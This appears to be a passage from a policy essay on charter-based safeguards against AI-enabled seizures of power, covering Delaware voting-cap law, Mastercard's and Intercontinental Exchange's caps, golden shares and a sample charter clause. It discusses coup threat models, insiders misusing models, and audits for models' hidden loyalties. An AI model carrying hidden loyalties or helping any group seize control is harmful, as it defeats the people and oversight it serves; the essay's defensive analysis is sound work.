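The most important objection to relying on company charters is that shares are only one source of control. Forethought's report considers heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI projects, and an ownership cap would not restrain a head of state or a military official. The recommendations in the report's summary cover rules for models, audits, security and government oversight, but not who may own a developer.

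Forethought also admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It adds that leaders cannot remove some safeguards alone, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. A charter clause that needs an outsider's consent to repeal could help, because a leader cannot remove it alone.

### What Delaware law permits

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts settled the legality of voting caps in a dispute over a small New England railroad. According to *Baker v. Providence & Worcester Company* (Quillen, 1976), the railroad's charter had since 1844 given each shareholder one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that. Nobody could vote more than a quarter of the shares, except as a proxy for others.

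Penn Central came to own 9,551 of the Providence and Worcester's 35,000 shares, which gave it only about 3% of the votes. The federal railroad regulator had agreed that Penn Central should run the much smaller railroad's line, on condition that the smaller railroad's charter changed to one vote per share. The Providence and Worcester kept its voting clause and ran its own trains for the first time in about eighty years. Penn Central went bankrupt, and its trustees sued.

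Quillen struck the clause down, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 1977. Chief Justice Herrmann reasoned that the clause limited the shareholder and not the share, since the same share would carry a full vote if a smaller owner held it. The clause therefore stayed in force despite a large hostile shareholder and a lawsuit.

The ruling still stands. Laster (2023), in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.*, found its reasoning "difficult to parse" but reached the same result more simply, holding that a charter may set votes by a formula that depends on who owns the share. Bumble, a dating company, had used this freedom to concentrate votes rather than limit them. It gave ten votes per share to its founder and to the investment firm Blackstone, and one to everyone else, which left the two of them with 92.2% of the votes.

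Ownership caps are harder to add after a company has issued shares. Under the Delaware statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a new cap does not bind existing shares unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it. Suppose a developer with 100 shares adopts a 15% cap, with the holders of 60 shares voting for it, and then issues 50 new shares. The cap binds the new shares but not the 40 whose holders did not vote for it. One buyer could probably acquire all 40, or 26.7% of the 150 shares.

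The company must also note the limit conspicuously on the shares or in a notice to their holders, unless the holders already know about it. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Chancery Court Issues Opinion Offering Rare Interpretation Of Stock Transfer Restriction* (2017) describes a case in which a company tried to revoke a shareholder's ownership under restrictions that did not bind him.

Waiting for a hostile buyer before adopting a cap is therefore risky. According to Chief Judge Latchum's opinion, when the drinks company Seagram bid for the oil company Conoco in 1981, Conoco changed its bylaws to restrict share transfers to foreigners, and Seagram, which was Canadian-controlled, went to court. Under the statute, a limit adopted that late would not bind shareholders who had voted against it.

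A voting cap avoids this problem, because the statute's rule on existing shares covers transfers and ownership and does not mention votes. Laster also cites a 1987 decision that let a company change the voting power of existing shares by giving long-term holders ten votes per share. But a founder whose super-voting shares form a separate class could block a voting cap in a class vote.

### Mastercard and the New York Stock Exchange

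Two large American companies already have ownership caps that an AI developer could copy. Mastercard's current charter (Mastercard, 2025) bars any person or group from owning more than 15% of its voting shares, except the Mastercard Foundation, a charity, which may own up to 20%. Competitors may not own any voting shares, and banks in Mastercard's payment network may hold them only briefly, without voting rights, before selling them.

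If someone buys more shares than the limit allows, the excess passes automatically to a trust that benefits a charity. The trustee, who must be independent of the company and the buyer, collects the dividends, casts the votes and must sell the shares within 20 days of hearing about them. The buyer gets back the lower of the purchase price and the sale price, so they cannot profit from breaking the limit and may lose money. For an excess share bought for $100, the buyer gets $100 if the trustee sells it for $120, but only $80 if the trustee sells it for $80.

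This happens even if Mastercard's board does nothing. At The Times and The Wall Street Journal, guardians had to confront an owner before a promise had any effect. But the board and a bare majority of shareholder votes can probably now repeal Mastercard's cap, because shareholders voted in 2021 to end the company's supermajority requirements, as Mastercard (2021) reported.

Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has a cap that is harder to lift. Its August 2026 charter bars anyone from casting more than 10% of the votes, and a holder's total includes the votes of anyone with whom they have an understanding, "whether or not in writing" (Intercontinental Exchange, 2026). Someone who wants to cast more must give 45 days' notice and persuade both the board and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The SEC also reviews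 changes to the charter, and Intercontinental Exchange (2025) reported an amendment that extended this review.

Another rule covers agreements not to vote. If a holder with 9 of 100 votes got the owners of 50 others to promise to abstain, the holder would have 9 of the remaining 50 votes, or 18%. The charter recalculates the 10% limit as if the 50 votes did not exist, which leaves the holder with 5 votes.

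A public regulator backs Intercontinental Exchange's ownership cap because the company runs exchanges, and the cap lapses if the company stops running them. No American regulator has similar authority over who controls an AI developer.

### A foundation that can refuse a sale

A developer without a regulator could give the veto to a private guardian. Supporters of steward ownership, who want companies to be controlled by the people who run them and committed to a purpose beyond profit, have done this with a golden share. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines the first two American companies to use it: Ziel, a clothing manufacturer, and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs.

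Both are small public benefit corporations with three kinds of shares. Founders, staff and other insiders hold the votes. Investors hold shares with a claim on profits but no ordinary votes. A foundation holds a golden share, which lets it veto a sale of the company, a change of mission, or a change to the rights of the shares. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss body, holds golden shares for companies, and its charter obliges it to veto any attempted sale. The Reuters trustees, by contrast, had discretion and approved a buyer. A foundation with a duty to veto is harder to persuade, but it also cannot approve a sale that would rescue the company.

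No court has tested this ownership model as a whole. Thomas thinks the veto is legally sound in Delaware, partly because a foundation that only blocks decisions is unlikely to owe other shareholders the duties of a controlling owner. But federal courts have refused to enforce some golden shares that let a creditor stop a company from filing for bankruptcy, so the veto should not cover bankruptcy filings.

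On its own, the golden-share model would suit an AI developer poorly because it gives insiders all the ordinary votes. If one founder held most of them, the foundation could stop that founder from selling the company but not from running it alone. Thomas similarly criticizes the veto for not covering the daily decisions on which a company's mission mostly depends.

### A sample clause

A developer could instead combine the foundation's veto with a voting cap and some rules about managers and models. A lawyer would need to add definitions, but the main terms might be:

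1. No person may cast more than 15% of the votes counted on any matter, whatever class of shares they hold. The company leaves the excess votes out of both the count and the total needed to pass a resolution.
2. A person's votes include those of their relatives, the companies they control, and anyone with whom they have an agreement or understanding, written or not, about buying, holding or voting the company's shares.
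3. No contract may give an investor, supplier, lender or customer the right to choose directors or the chief executive, or let them seize the company's models after a default.
4. The directors other than the chief executive nominate new directors, keep a successor ready, and may dismiss the chief executive at any time.
5. Nobody, including the chief executive, may use or alter the most capable models outside the controls that apply to other staff. Only a committee of directors who are not executives may change those controls, and outside auditors check them every year.
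6. An independent trust holds one special share with no claim on profits. Without its written consent, the company may not change this clause, merge, move its legal home to another state, or transfer its most capable models to another company.
7. The trust must answer requests within 30 days and publish its reasons. It may let a particular holder cast up to 25% of the votes, for no more than two years.

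### Testing the clause

Suppose someone acquires 51 of a developer's 100 shares, and 60% of the other 49 shares vote, casting 29.4 votes. The buyer may then cast about 5.2 votes, or 15% of the 34.6 total. To win, the buyer needs about 41% of the other votes cast. The buyer would have to gain that support by persuasion, which a cap should allow.

The buyer's better option is to offer all shareholders a high price if they repeal the cap. The trust could refuse or consent. The 25% ceiling on waivers would not help, because the trust could consent to repealing the whole clause. Requiring two shareholder votes a year apart would make repeal slower and more public.

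Under a 15% cap, four holders who secretly cooperated could win with 60% of the votes. They would need six holders at a 10% cap and eleven at 5%. A lower cap makes a secret alliance harder to organise, but it also prevents honest large investors from supervising managers. The clause counts unwritten understandings, but someone has to prove them. The trust could be given power to demand documents and suspend disputed votes until a court decides.

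The clause would permit non-voting stakes like those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic, but the cap would apply if the shares later gained votes. A large non-voting investor can still exert influence by threatening to sell or to withhold new money, but it cannot use that influence to appoint a director.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong group. Both weakened ordinary shareholders but remained exposed to "superstakeholders", its term for scarce staff and large technology suppliers, such as Microsoft at OpenAI, that have a stake in future profits.

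The clause would void a supplier's right to name directors and stop a lender from taking the models as security, but it could not make a supplier keep providing computers. A developer that depends on one supplier would have to heed that supplier regardless of the developer's charter. The clause would be weakest in bankruptcy, because the trust could not veto the filing and a court might approve a sale to a buyer the trust would have refused.

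The voting cap does nothing to restrain a chief executive who owns little. The rule on dismissal would help because it keeps the chief executive out of choosing directors and requires a successor to be ready, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. But the staff could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and dismissal would achieve little if the former chief executive still controlled access to the models.

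**Misuse by an insider.** An engineer or executive could secretly use a model, or alter it to serve them, without casting a vote. The rule on model access forbids this, but a charter cannot block a computer command. The company would need technical controls that log each use and require a second person's approval for sensitive changes. The charter would stop an executive from using the authority of the job to quietly switch those controls off.

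**Government pressure.** In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

The clause could not have prevented this dispute, because the government was acting as a customer and a state, not as a shareholder. It would help more against a demand for a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel, because the trust would have to consent to the charter change. A chief executive could also truthfully claim to lack the authority to waive the controls on the models. But officials could punish the company anyway, and Congress could override the charter. Dispersed control might even make a developer easier to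 pressure, because a founder with a secure majority can lose contracts without fear of dismissal.

### Objections to the clause

The clause could make capital more expensive. If investors demanded a 10% discount, a developer raising $50 billion would have to issue shares otherwise worth about $55.6 billion, costing its existing owners $5.6 billion. Thomas quotes Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, saying many investors were reluctant to accept a deal without votes and worried about their returns. But Mastercard, which has an ownership cap, is one of the world's most valuable financial companies, and Anthropic's new investors accepted having no control. The Independent's founders learned that terms like these are easier to get before a company needs a rescuer.

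Deadlock is a more technical danger. Suppose a founder owns 70 of 100 votes and the other holders own 30. Under the cap the founder may cast only about 5.3, so even a unanimous vote would total only 35.3. If the total stayed at 100, no resolution that needed a majority of all votes could pass. The sample clause avoids this by removing the excess votes from the total as well. Laster reads the Providence and Worcester clause the same way, but a developer should spell this out in its charter rather than rely on a court to infer it.

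Holding the trust accountable is harder. If trustees choose their own successors, they answer to nobody, but if the company chooses them, they may answer to its managers. The sample clause borrows a deadline and a duty to give reasons from the Belgian powers that the European Court of Justice upheld. A court could also review the trust's decisions, though its judges would know little about AI. Giving a state attorney general the right to sue the trustees, as with a charity, would make them accountable without letting the company dismiss them.

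The most serious objection is that founders with control have no reason to agree. The rule on allies would cut the joint vote of Anthropic's founders from 50.1% to 15%, and Musk and Zuckerberg would lose their majorities. All of them could block the change.

Founders are more likely to agree to such a clause before they know who will end up in control. Forethought argues that leaders in general have good reason to support strong protections if they imagine that someone else might seize power. OpenAI's founders were in that position in 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk's demands. A new company could adopt the clause at its founding, when each founder has reason to worry that another will take control.

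An established founder might accept a cap that takes effect later. Bumble's founder and Blackstone lose their extra votes seven years after the listing, or earlier if their combined stake falls below 7.5%. The founder also loses hers if she is neither an employee nor a director. A developer could let its founders keep their extra votes on similar terms and apply the 15% cap to them afterwards. However, the most dangerous years might come before the cap applies.

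### Regulators and access rules

A law could bind founders who refuse a charter clause. American banks already work under such rules. Anyone who wants 10% or more of a bank's voting shares generally has to notify a federal regulator first, and a company that wants 25% needs the Federal Reserve's approval. Regulators consider the buyer's finances, competence and record. Shareholders cannot vote to remove these rules in return for a high price, as they can with a charter clause.

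For AI developers, the law would have to cover existing owners as well as buyers, or it would protect the founders who already have control. The law would also make voluntary ownership caps easier to defend in court, because Delaware law conclusively presumes that a cap has a reasonable purpose if it helps the company comply with a regulatory requirement.

However, requiring approval gives the government power, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A president who could approve or reject every developer's owners might favour loyal ones. The law would need an independent regulator, published criteria, deadlines and court review, all of which the U.S. Steel golden share lacks.

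Rules on access to models address the coup argument more directly than limits on shares do, and a founder can accept them without giving up any votes. Forethought recommends security that works even against senior executives, and audits that check models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

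A founder with full control can also repeal access rules. If Musk loosened the controls on SpaceX's models, the board could object but could not dismiss him. Access rules therefore need protection like the trust's veto. But a developer that could adopt only one safeguard would probably do better with access rules than with a cap, because they restrain engineers, hired chief executives and founders alike, and a founder who would never give up a majority might still accept audits.
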